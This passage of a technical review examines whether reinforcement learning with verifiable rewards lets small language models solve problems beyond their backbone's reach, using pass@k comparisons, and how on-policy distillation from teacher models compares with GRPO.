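The short and long runs also differ in token limit, training problems and rollouts per step, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of run length. These results also do not include a run of thousands of steps from an undistilled 1.5B model. Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek's long run at that size, with about 8,000 steps and at least 32,000 tokens per response, would take at least 70,000 A100 hours, and they chose a distilled backbone to avoid using that much compute. It is therefore unclear whether a 1.5B model needs distillation to reach these AIME scores or whether distillation only greatly reduces the compute required.

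## Whether reinforcement learning can exceed what the backbone already samples

The *JustRL* recipe raised a distilled 1.5B model from 29.9% to 52.6% on the 2024 AIME. The model may have learned to solve problems that used to be out of its reach, or it may only succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally. If reinforcement learning only does the latter, the backbone sets a ceiling on what training can achieve. The *JustRL* result is compatible with such a ceiling, because in a separate test mentioned earlier, the same backbone solved 79.8% of the 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, well above the trained model's accuracy.

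### The pass@k test

When k is large, pass@k includes problems that a model solves only rarely, so it estimates how many problems the model can solve at all. Researchers compare the backbone's pass@k curve with the trained model's to test whether training increased that number.

Suppose a test has ten problems. The backbone solves two of them 60% of the time, six of them 5% of the time, and the last two never. After training, the model solves four of the eight solvable problems 90% of the time and never solves the remaining six of the ten.

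| Attempts per problem (k) | Backbone | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 36% |
| 4 | 31% | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 64 | 78% | 40% |
| 256 | 80% | 40% |

With one attempt per question, the trained model solves more than twice as many problems as the backbone. The two solve equally many at about eight attempts. With 64 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer, the backbone solves almost twice as many as the trained model.

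Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy score. Researchers therefore generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct answer in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

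A model assigns some probability to almost any text, so it would eventually solve every problem if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. "Unsolvable" in these experiments therefore always means unsolved within k attempts. A model that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in two has in practice gained an ability, even though its backbone could in principle have solved the problem.

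### Backbones overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models that other groups had already trained. For mathematics, they used Zeng and colleagues' 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models and 8B Llama model, as well as Oat-Zero-7B and the 32B DAPO model. They also tested 7B and 14B programming models and a 7B model that reads images. They sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on the easier mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the 2024 AIME.

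With few samples per problem (small k), the trained models solved more problems, but the backbones overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B backbone solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen2.5-7B backbone solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a group of programming problems, the backbone solved 23 and the trained model 20, only one of which the backbone had missed. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) puts the share of problems solved only by the trained model at 0–1% in Yue and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME and MATH-500.

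Yue and colleagues also followed one run of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, unseen problems | pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
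| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on unseen problems rose by 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. At the end, the trained model's accuracy was still less than half of the backbone's pass@256, so it was far from reliably solving every problem the backbone could already solve within 256 samples.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k at large k, because a model gets many chances to hit the right number. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. For 24 of the 25 problems they examined for the backbone, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. They could judge only six AIME problems, and the same was true of five.

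One explanation for the ceiling that the backbone sets is how the model explores. Most rollouts stay close to what pretraining made likely, and those that stray far from it are usually nonsense and earn no reward. Reward therefore mostly selects among solutions that the backbone already writes.

None of those models was smaller than 7B. In conference slides, Yue and colleagues extended the result to 72B models and to Magistral-medium, a reasoning model close to the strongest of its time. There is less evidence for small models. Yue and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pass@k fell rapidly when a 0.5B Qwen2.5 model was trained on GSM8K. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that the trained model's lead over its backbone narrowed as k grew at 1.5B but stayed wide at 7B to 9B, and attributes the difference to the small model's limited capacity. That test stopped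 at k = 16, before Yue and colleagues' curves usually crossed, so the larger models might also have lost their lead at higher k.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A trained model can also score higher because it finishes its answers within the token limit. Yang compared 20 published models of 1.5B to 32B with the seven backbones they started from. All seven were "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer, a kind that Yue and colleagues had barely tested. Yang sampled eight answers per problem at several token limits and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

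- **Finishing** is the gain from completing more answers before the limit.
- **Reliability** is the gain from being right more often in the answers that the model completes.
- **Reach** is what the trained model scores on problems that its backbone completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus what the backbone scores on problems that the trained model got wrong in the same way.

Subtracting the reverse case matters because eight attempts often miss a problem that a model solves occasionally. Without this subtraction, chance alone would make every trained model seem to have learned something new.

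Accuracy is the share of answers a model completes times the share of those it gets right. Suppose a backbone completes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After training, it completes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for 54%. Completing more answers accounts for (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6 = 18 points of the gain, and getting more of the completed answers right accounts for 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 6 points.

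At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, which the backbones often reached before finishing, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. The next table gives the average change on physics problems, in percentage points, at the token limit each model had trained with.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose backbone often hit the limit | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose backbone almost always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
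| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach averaged 0.3 points and never exceeded 2.1 on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Yang gave the backbone 56 more attempts in 121 of these cases, and it solved the problem in 87. In most of the remaining 34, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models generated new answers, or the two answers differed only in how they were written. The trained model had done real physics that the backbone had failed to do in only five of the 144 cases.

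Yang's strict definition of reach excludes problems that the backbone never solved but sometimes failed to finish. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for models whose backbones usually finished and a third for the rest. With eight attempts per problem, the method is also much less sensitive than a test with 256. All seven backbones had already learned long reasoning, so the small reach is weak evidence about what RLVR adds to a plain base model.

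The token limit can also make a model's ceiling look lower than it is. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, without changing the model, cut the share of problems that counted as hard for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 33.1% to 10.6%.

### The case for long training

The main opposing evidence comes from ProRL, the Nvidia project whose 1.5B model kept almost all of its reported AIME gain when Tu and colleagues re-tested it. ProRL's developers claim that thousands of steps of reinforcement learning expand the set of problems a model can solve, including problems that the starting model could not solve at all. Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for far less time.

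ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned long reasoning from a far stronger teacher. This is the usual objection to its result, and it is a good reason not to credit reinforcement learning with everything the final model can do. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR, raised a 7B model's pass@k at every value of k, and they suggest that a distilled start gives reinforcement learning better material to select from. But if the trained model solves problems that the distilled model cannot, reinforcement learning has still exceeded its starting point, wherever the distilled model's ability came from.

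Yang's measurements of ProRL v2, the project's second version, bear more directly on the claim. The model trained for 3,000 steps with an 8,000-token limit, about half of what its backbone typically writes on an AIME problem. On physics, its whole gain came from finishing more of its answers. But ProRL v2 also provides some of the best evidence among the 20 models that reinforcement learning can exceed what the backbone already samples. It reliably solved three problems that its backbone got wrong in all eight attempts, and the reverse never happened. It also accounts for two of the five confirmed physics cases.

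If problems that the backbone never solved but sometimes left unfinished count as unsolved, ProRL v2's reach rises to 6.7 points, the only clear increase among the models that Yang checked in this way. A larger token limit accounts for only part of the trained models' wins on such problems. Where backbones often hit the original limit, they solved 44% of these problems when allowed 64,000 tokens. Yang classifies the wins as changed behaviour, not new knowledge, because the backbone did not complete all eight attempts, though a developer who needs correct answers would have little reason to care about the distinction. A later check supports Yang's classification, since the backbone's samples contained the decisive step in 56 of the 57 such cases examined.

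Long training does not guarantee that a model will exceed what its backbone already samples, since the number of training steps barely correlated with this ability across Yang's models. ProRL suggests that a distilled 1.5B model has room to improve, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can replace the distillation.

### Problems that begin with no successes

The most direct test of whether reinforcement learning can exceed what the backbone already samples uses problems the backbone failed in every sampled attempt. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem in each pass. They then tracked 976 problems from three other benchmarks, including 265 that the backbone had failed in all 256 attempts at each.

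After two passes, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the backbone had not solved, each at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them. By then it had also lost 152 of the 711 problems that the backbone had solved, so the total number within reach had fallen by 114. The overall fall in pass@256 does not show that training also brought some problems into reach.

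Some of those gains are noise, however. A problem with a true success rate of 0.4% fails 256 times in a row about 36% of the time, so it can look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the success rate has not changed, a single success in the later test is as likely as not to be chance, while five successes after none have a probability of about 3%. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had one success and only three had five or more. The evidence for the losses is stronger, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five successes before training.

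Choosing problems because a model has just solved them also inflates its measured accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results on eight problems selected because one method had solved them within 16 attempts. The method's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in those 16 attempts and 3.6% over 256.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that the model solved no new problems after the early stage of a run. By step 275, it could no longer solve 33 of the 91 problems it had solved at step 50. Some of this loss may be a formatting failure, because the model no longer gave any answer the checker could read on those 33 problems.

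Repeated attempts may be enough for a model to learn a problem in its training set. If its success rate is 1%, most groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer, but over 20 passes the model makes 160 attempts and has an 80% chance of at least one success, which GRPO then reinforces strongly. Chen and colleagues' 976 problems were not in the training set, so any real gains on them must have come from what the model learned on other problems.

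A model can also learn from failures if the algorithm allows it. Chen and colleagues trained one version of the model only on groups of eight failed rollouts. The model would have learned nothing from these groups under GRPO, so they used an advantage that stays negative when every rollout is wrong. Each update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers, including correct ones. This raised pass@256 above the backbone's on difficult benchmarks, while training only on groups with more successes tended to lower it. Many of the all-failure groups probably came from problems the model could sometimes solve, since a model with a 5% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time.

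They then built a method that concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the three other benchmarks, its pass@256 was within half a point of the backbone's. Its ordinary accuracy was about 1 to 2.5 points below GRPO's where the two can be compared. With only one run per method, the results are better evidence that the method prevents losses in pass@256 than that it lets the model solve new problems.

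Some groups of failed rollouts are closer to success than others. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B backbone for ten steps on a fixed set of 1,024 problems. They found that in failed rollouts on problems the model soon solved, it was more uncertain early in its answers, with several plausible next tokens at many points, than in failed rollouts on problems it kept failing, where it settled on one approach sooner. Their method penalizes failed rollouts more strongly when they show more early uncertainty, because they reason that the model can still change course there. They report that pass@256 rose by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 points on the 2025 exam, or three and two more problems solved.

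Their counts also show that much of this movement is noise. In one continuation of the run, 120 training problems went from no success in 64 attempts to at least one, while 116 went the other way. Ordinary GRPO also seems to gain little from very hard problems alone. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) reports little or no improvement when the training set contained only problems the model had failed 64 times in a row.

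### Diversity is separate from strength

The claim that stronger backbones give more diverse attempts combines strength, the probability that an attempt is correct, with diversity, how much the attempts differ from one another. A weak model can produce eight different wrong answers, and a strong one can produce the same correct solution eight times. GRPO learns nothing from either group.

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, found that diversity fell as model size increased in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. When each model made 64 attempts at the 2024 AIME problems, the 1.7B model gave about 37 different final answers per problem and the 14B model about 30. This measure partly reflects weakness, since each problem has only one correct answer and all the others are wrong. The pass@k curves are better evidence. The 4B model trailed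 the 8B model at small k, but overtook it at about 32 attempts and overtook the 14B model at around 200.

Xu and colleagues used this variety to train larger models. A small model with fixed parameters wrote all or most of the rollouts at first, and its share fell steadily to zero over the first half of training. An 8B model trained this way with a 1.7B model scored 23.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.0% for ordinary GRPO. The score fell to 14.7% when they filtered the small model's rollouts to be no more varied than the large model's, so the variety seems to have mattered.

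When the 8B model trained only on the small model's rollouts throughout, it improved quickly, then stalled and got worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between the fixed small model and the changing 8B model. They credit distillation from larger Qwen3 models with keeping the small Qwen3 models' varied solutions coherent. Without that training, a small model's varied solutions might be less useful.

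These results contradict the idea that a stronger backbone is always more diverse, but they do not make a small backbone a better starting point when rollouts are few. With groups of eight, the larger Qwen3 model is still more likely to produce at least one correct answer, because the curves don't cross until about 32 attempts. The small model does better only with more attempts than a small project can usually run, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments the large model was the one that learned.

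Sampling more randomly from a trained model does not fully restore the range of problems it could solve before training. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens, until its output was about as varied as the backbone's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the backbone's.

### What the backbone needs before training

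If RLVR mostly makes existing successes more frequent, a backbone is best judged by its pass@k on the training problems, with k close to the number of attempts the run will make at each problem. For example, a run with eight rollouts per problem in each of 20 passes makes 160 attempts at each problem. A backbone with low single-attempt accuracy and high pass@160 has a lot of room to improve, as Qwen2.5-7B did with 10% at one attempt and 69% at 256. If pass@160 is also low, a different backbone or easier problems will probably help more than additional training steps.

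Yang's results mean that this measurement needs a generous token limit. A backbone that reaches the limit before answering may already be able to reason through the problem, and reinforcement learning can teach it to finish. In these experiments, RLVR rarely taught backbones to solve problems when they completed their answers but got them wrong every time.

ProRL lowers the parameter count that seems necessary, since its 1.5B-parameter model kept improving over thousands of training steps, but that model had already learned to reason from a teacher. For a group choosing among small models, that earlier training deserves more attention than the parameter count.

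A long run of failures is a much stronger sign that a problem will stay unsolved than a single group of rollouts with no correct answer. Of the problems that Chen and colleagues' backbone failed 256 times, 86% were still unsolved after the full 20 passes. In Xu and colleagues' curves, the stronger model does better than the more varied one when the budget allows only a few rollouts per problem.

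## Distillation from a stronger model

A backbone learns little about a problem from an outcome reward until one of its attempts succeeds. Distillation avoids this by training a small model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of a stronger model, the teacher, which gives the student a target to learn from even on problems it has never solved. In DeepSeek's comparison at 32B parameters, distillation beat reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on the 2024 AIME. Distillation also depends on certain conditions, many of which researchers worked out only in 2026.

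### Fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions

The simpler kind of distillation is SFT on the teacher's solutions to a set of prompts. The developer may first drop solutions with wrong answers. Training then raises the probability that the student assigns to each token in the solutions. The loss is the sum of −log π(y) over these tokens, where π(y) is the student's probability for token y, given the prompt and the teacher's text so far.

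The distillation loss is largest on teacher tokens to which the student assigns low probability. If the student would sample a token once in 10,000 attempts, the first teacher solution containing it produces a large update toward it. GRPO cannot reinforce that token until the student samples it.

The weakness of this method is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), if the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, the rest of its answer continues from text unlike anything in its training, and errors compound.

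### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation avoids this problem by training on the student's own text. One training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a rollout, and the training program records the probability it gave each token.
2. The teacher processes the same text in a single pass, which yields the probability it would have given each token. The teacher generates nothing itself.
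3. Each token y gets its own advantage, A = log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y).
4. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

The training minimises the reverse KL divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = average over the student's samples of [log π_student(y) − log π_teacher(y)]

This is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. It is called "reverse" because it averages over the student's samples. SFT on the teacher's solutions minimises the forward version, which averages over the teacher's samples.

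Suppose the problem is 2 + 3 × 4, and the student adds before multiplying and writes "5 × 4".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| × | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.18 |

Under GRPO, all three tokens would share one advantage, which would be zero if every other rollout in the group were also wrong. With distillation, the update falls almost entirely on "5", where the mistake happened. The "4" is slightly encouraged because it is a sensible continuation of "5 ×". Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real rollout about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

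Distillation scores each token, so the student can learn from an unfinished answer. Jayadas and colleagues' 0.8B search agent got no reward for rollouts that hit the token limit, but with distillation those rollouts would still produce a training signal.

### How much one rollout can teach

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout is, and reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. With a success rate p, the average is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, or 0.47 at p = 0.1, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.01 at p = 0.001. A weak backbone therefore gets far less than one bit from each attempt at a hard problem. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a teacher's scores instead provide information in proportion to the number of tokens.

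However, most of those scores are close to zero. *Residual Advantage* (2026) measured them on 256 responses from an untrained 1.7B student. The student gave at least 90% probability to 61% of the tokens it wrote, and these tokens received under 1% of the guidance. Half of the guidance came from the 4% of tokens to which the teacher gave almost no probability. In a response of 1,000 tokens, about 40 tokens would carry half the guidance, which is still much more feedback than one reward for the whole response.

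On-policy distillation also doesn't compare rollouts with each other, so it doesn't need groups. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7B base model with 1, 2 or 8 rollouts per prompt and the same total compute. One rollout on each of many prompts gave the highest accuracy. For a project that can run only a few rollouts per prompt, not needing groups is probably the method's greatest advantage over GRPO.

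More information per rollout does not guarantee a better result. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project, Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH for 100 steps, with four prompts per step and four rollouts per prompt. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52% with outcome rewards, and to about 43% with scores from an 8B teacher. The experiment favoured outcome rewards in two ways. The untrained student already solved 53.5% of MATH-500 problems within four attempts, so many groups must have been informative. The teacher's solutions also averaged about 3,200 tokens, so learning to write like the teacher pushed the student towards the 1,536-token limit.

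### What Thinking Machines Lab measured

Thinking Machines Lab reports two savings, which come from different experiments.

The more practical experiment started with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 solutions by a 32B reasoning model raised its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolation from the earlier trend suggests that continuing with SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation used about 9 times less compute than that estimate if the teacher's solutions for SFT already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them first.

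Alibaba had reported a similar result for its Qwen3 models. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

The larger figure, a 50- to 100-fold saving over reinforcement learning, comes from a narrower test. The company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, which accounts for the rest of the saving.

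The experiment shows how quickly a student can copy a skill that reinforcement learning has already found, but it doesn't show that distillation can find the skill, because the reinforcement learning run had to come first. A developer who wants a single model and has no teacher would save no compute by distilling. One who can download a suitable teacher avoids most of the compute because someone else has already trained it.

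The student also needed very little variety in its training problems. In another test, it came close to the teacher's AIME score after training on one calculus problem for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each.

On-policy distillation has since become common in large training projects. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, its flagship model.

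### Why a stronger teacher can teach less

Later studies confirmed that on-policy distillation can be fast but also found teachers that barely helped. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven student-teacher pairs. Each run lasted 200 steps, with one rollout on each of 64 prompts per step. The table gives the student's gain, averaged over three tests, and the share of the original student-teacher gap that training closed.

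| Student | Teacher | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | The same model after reinforcement learning (*JustRL*) | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, maths | R1-Distill-7B | 2.8 | 16% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 14% |
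| Qwen3-4B, code | The same model after reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | Qwen3-14B | 0.8 | 13% |

In the *JustRL* row, the student recovered 71% of the teacher's advantage from 12,800 rollouts, whereas the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher used about 9 million.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that larger teachers closed less of the gap. That measure understates the benefit of strong teachers, since the largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher. For both maths students, a larger teacher helped much more after it had been trained with reinforcement learning.

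Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found the same for the distilled 1.5B model. Using its *JustRL* version as the teacher closed more than 80% of the gap, while using the 7B model, which scored slightly higher than *JustRL*, produced no improvement. They argue that a teacher must reason similarly to the student and have learned something the student has not. The distilled 1.5B and 7B models learned from the same R1 solutions, so the 7B model may have had little new to teach.

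A mismatch between teacher and student does harm because on-policy distillation, like GRPO, can only reinforce what the student samples. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* that an update barely changes the probability of a token the student almost never produces, however strongly the teacher prefers it.

Suppose that the student can continue its text with one of three tokens.

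| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Share of the probability that token A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.05 | – |
| B | 0.099 | 0.05 | 99.5% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.5% |

The last column gives the average effect of one small update. The update lowers the student's probability of A, but because the student rarely samples C, nearly all of the freed probability goes to B, which is also unlikely under the teacher. SFT on the teacher's solutions would push C up about 95 times as strongly, since C appears in 90% of them. The student still needs a lucky sample, but only of a single token rather than a whole correct solution, which is much more likely.

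The mismatch can also damage the rest of the student's text. Zhang and colleagues examined a batch in which the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ended its answer with a marker to which the teacher assigned a probability about six billion times lower than the student did. That token accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 sampled tokens had on each other's updates. Continued training on such mismatches led the student to write long, repetitive answers.

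### Whether fine-tuning first solves the mismatch

One remedy is to run SFT on the teacher's solutions first, so that the student begins to sample the tokens the teacher prefers, and then switch to on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab followed this order in its 8B experiment. Li, Zuo and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions from a 4B teacher. The fine-tuned student outperformed the one without SFT throughout the on-policy stage.

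Zhao and colleagues found no such benefit. Their distilled 1.5B student reached 40.2% with SFT first and 42.7% without it, and their Qwen3-1.7B student reached 22.6% with it and 22.7% without. The students' starting points may explain the disagreement. Li, Zuo and colleagues started with a base model, which had the most to gain from learning the teacher's style, while both of Zhao and colleagues' students had already had extensive post-training. SFT seems worthwhile for a base model and less so for one that already writes long solutions.

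Choosing a different teacher may help more. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, found that students came close to their teacher's level when both came from the same base model, even on Chinese problems after training only in English. Stronger teachers from a different base model produced weaker students.

### Problems the student always fails

Distillation would be most valuable on problems where GRPO gets no signal, but the evidence on those problems is mixed. Li, Kong and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5B student on three sets of 25,000 maths problems. The teacher had solved the problems in one set on all four attempts and those in another on none, and the third set was a random mixture. The student's final accuracy was almost the same with each set. When they kept only the problems that the student had failed four times in a row, its average accuracy was 41.4%,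 the same as without filtering.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, however, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Phi-4 models only on competition problems that the models were failing, and accuracy on those problems fell. This happened in all eight combinations of model and distillation method they tested, even though the students' token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the models were not failing most of the training problems.

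Part of the difference may come from how hard the problems were, because a student that solves a problem 30% of the time still fails four times in a row 24% of the time. A teacher's scores may also be less useful on text that has already gone wrong. In the ice-cube example, the teacher scored the wrong answer as a reasonable ending.

Li, Zuo and colleagues measured this loss of guidance over long texts. They cut off a 1.5B student's rollouts at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. In their training runs, rollout limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens worked best and training became unstable with longer ones, which is a serious restriction for long solutions and agents.

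A mixed training set therefore seems safer than one made up only of failures. Distillation always gives the student a training signal on problems it cannot solve, but that signal does not always teach it to solve them.

### Combining the teacher with a reward

Neither kind of distillation checks whether an answer is correct, so several researchers have added the teacher's scores to GRPO. In *KDRL* (2025), Xu, Zhu and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and subtracted a penalty from the GRPO objective:

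objective = GRPO − β × average of ½ (log π_teacher(y) − log π_student(y))²

The average covers every token the student sampled, and β was usually 0.002. In one variant, β fell gradually from 0.005 to 0.001, so the teacher had the most influence at the start. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026), which uses the same kind of penalty, explains that the two signals should be added because the teacher's term still provides a gradient when every GRPO advantage is zero, whereas multiplying the advantage by the teacher's score would give no gradient.

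The student was a 1.5B model already trained with one stage of reinforcement learning, and the teacher was a 7B model also trained with reinforcement learning. Each method ran for 280 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt.

| Training | Average over six maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 54.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.1 |
| GRPO with teacher, fixed β | 56.8 |
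| GRPO with teacher, falling β | 57.2 |

Comparing the methods at equal step counts favours those that use a teacher, because their steps take longer. In the 80 hours that the combined method needed for 280 steps, GRPO could run about 460, and by then it had caught up with on-policy distillation but not with the combined method.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the teacher only on groups with no correct rollout, where GRPO most needs help. This improved results less than using the teacher on every wrong rollout, so a teacher is also useful in groups that contain some correct rollouts.

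### Training the teacher and the student together

KDRL needs a teacher that someone has already trained. CoDistill-GRPO, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids a separate stage by training a 7B and a 1.5B Qwen2.5-Math model at the same time. At each step:

1. The 1.5B model writes 14 rollouts per prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward r for accuracy and format.
2. The 7B model computes its own probability for every token.
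3. Each rollout gets a combined reward for the small model, r̃ = r + α × (1/N) × Σ log(π_large(y) / π_small(y)), where the sum covers the tokens of the rollout and N is the token limit of 3,072.
4. Training keeps the four rollouts with the highest r̃ and the four with the lowest.
5. The 1.5B model learns from r̃ minus the group's average. The 7B model learns from r alone, with a correction for the fact that another model wrote the text.

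The second part of r̃ breaks ties between wrong answers, but only weakly. If two wrong answers of 600 tokens each have log-ratios that average −0.1 and −0.2 per token, then with α = 1 their rewards differ by about 0.02, while a wrong answer and a right one differ by 1. Kwon and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the difference stays small. Averaging over the rollout also loses the main benefit of standard on-policy distillation, which is information about which token was at fault.

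The table gives the 1.5B model's results on Minerva and its average over four maths benchmarks.

| Training | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 32.6 |
| GRPO | 25.9 | 47.1 |
| Fixed 7B teacher | 27.1 | 48.3 |
| CoDistill-GRPO, α = 1 | 29.1 | 48.8 |
| CoDistill-GRPO, α = 2 | 32.0 | 49.2 |
| CoDistill-GRPO, α = 1, with 50-token openings by the 7B model | 28.3 | 49.9 |

The headline result, on Minerva with α = 2, was a gain of 11.6 points over the untrained model and about 6 over GRPO. CoDistill-GRPO did best on Minerva, and its average gain over GRPO was between 1.6 and 2.7 points. Some of the difference may come from extra rollouts, since CoDistill-GRPO generated 14 per prompt and GRPO generated 8. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO raised the average from 9.2 to 9.9 and CoDistill-GRPO raised it to 11.1.

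The fixed-teacher row is Kwon and colleagues' version of KDRL. It adds the teacher's scores to the reward, as in step 3, and uses the best of several GRPO-trained checkpoints of the 7B model as the teacher. Xu and colleagues had found that putting the scores in the reward made training collapse. They summed the log-ratios over the whole response instead of averaging them, so the teacher's part could outweigh the reward for a correct answer in a long response. The row therefore compares a fixed teacher with one that trains alongside the student, and the difference of 0.5 to 1.6 points is weak evidence for joint training.

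Joint training with CoDistill-GRPO makes each step for the 7B model about 18% faster than GRPO, because the small model writes the rollouts. That figure excludes the extra rollouts and a final stage of ordinary GRPO. The 7B model averaged 53.7% without the final stage and 57.3% with it, compared with 57.9% for GRPO. The method therefore saves some time for a developer who wants both models, but the larger one has to finish training on its own rollouts.

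### What the student inherits

On-policy distillation makes a student more like its teacher, whether or not the teacher is better. Li, Zuo and colleagues showed this by training the *JustRL* 1.5B model with its own version from before reinforcement learning as the teacher. The student lost almost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Using the distilled 7B model as the teacher had the same effect, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it.

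Distillation can also transfer a teacher's weaknesses, including in subjects the training prompts don't cover. When Li, Kong and colleagues used *JustRL* as a teacher on maths problems, the student's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell below its starting point because *JustRL* was worse at science than the student. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), the teacher was a model that reads images and often failed to complete its solutions to geometry problems. On-policy distillation from this teacher erased the student's ability to finish solutions, which it had learned through SFT. SFT on complete solutions alone avoided much of the damage.

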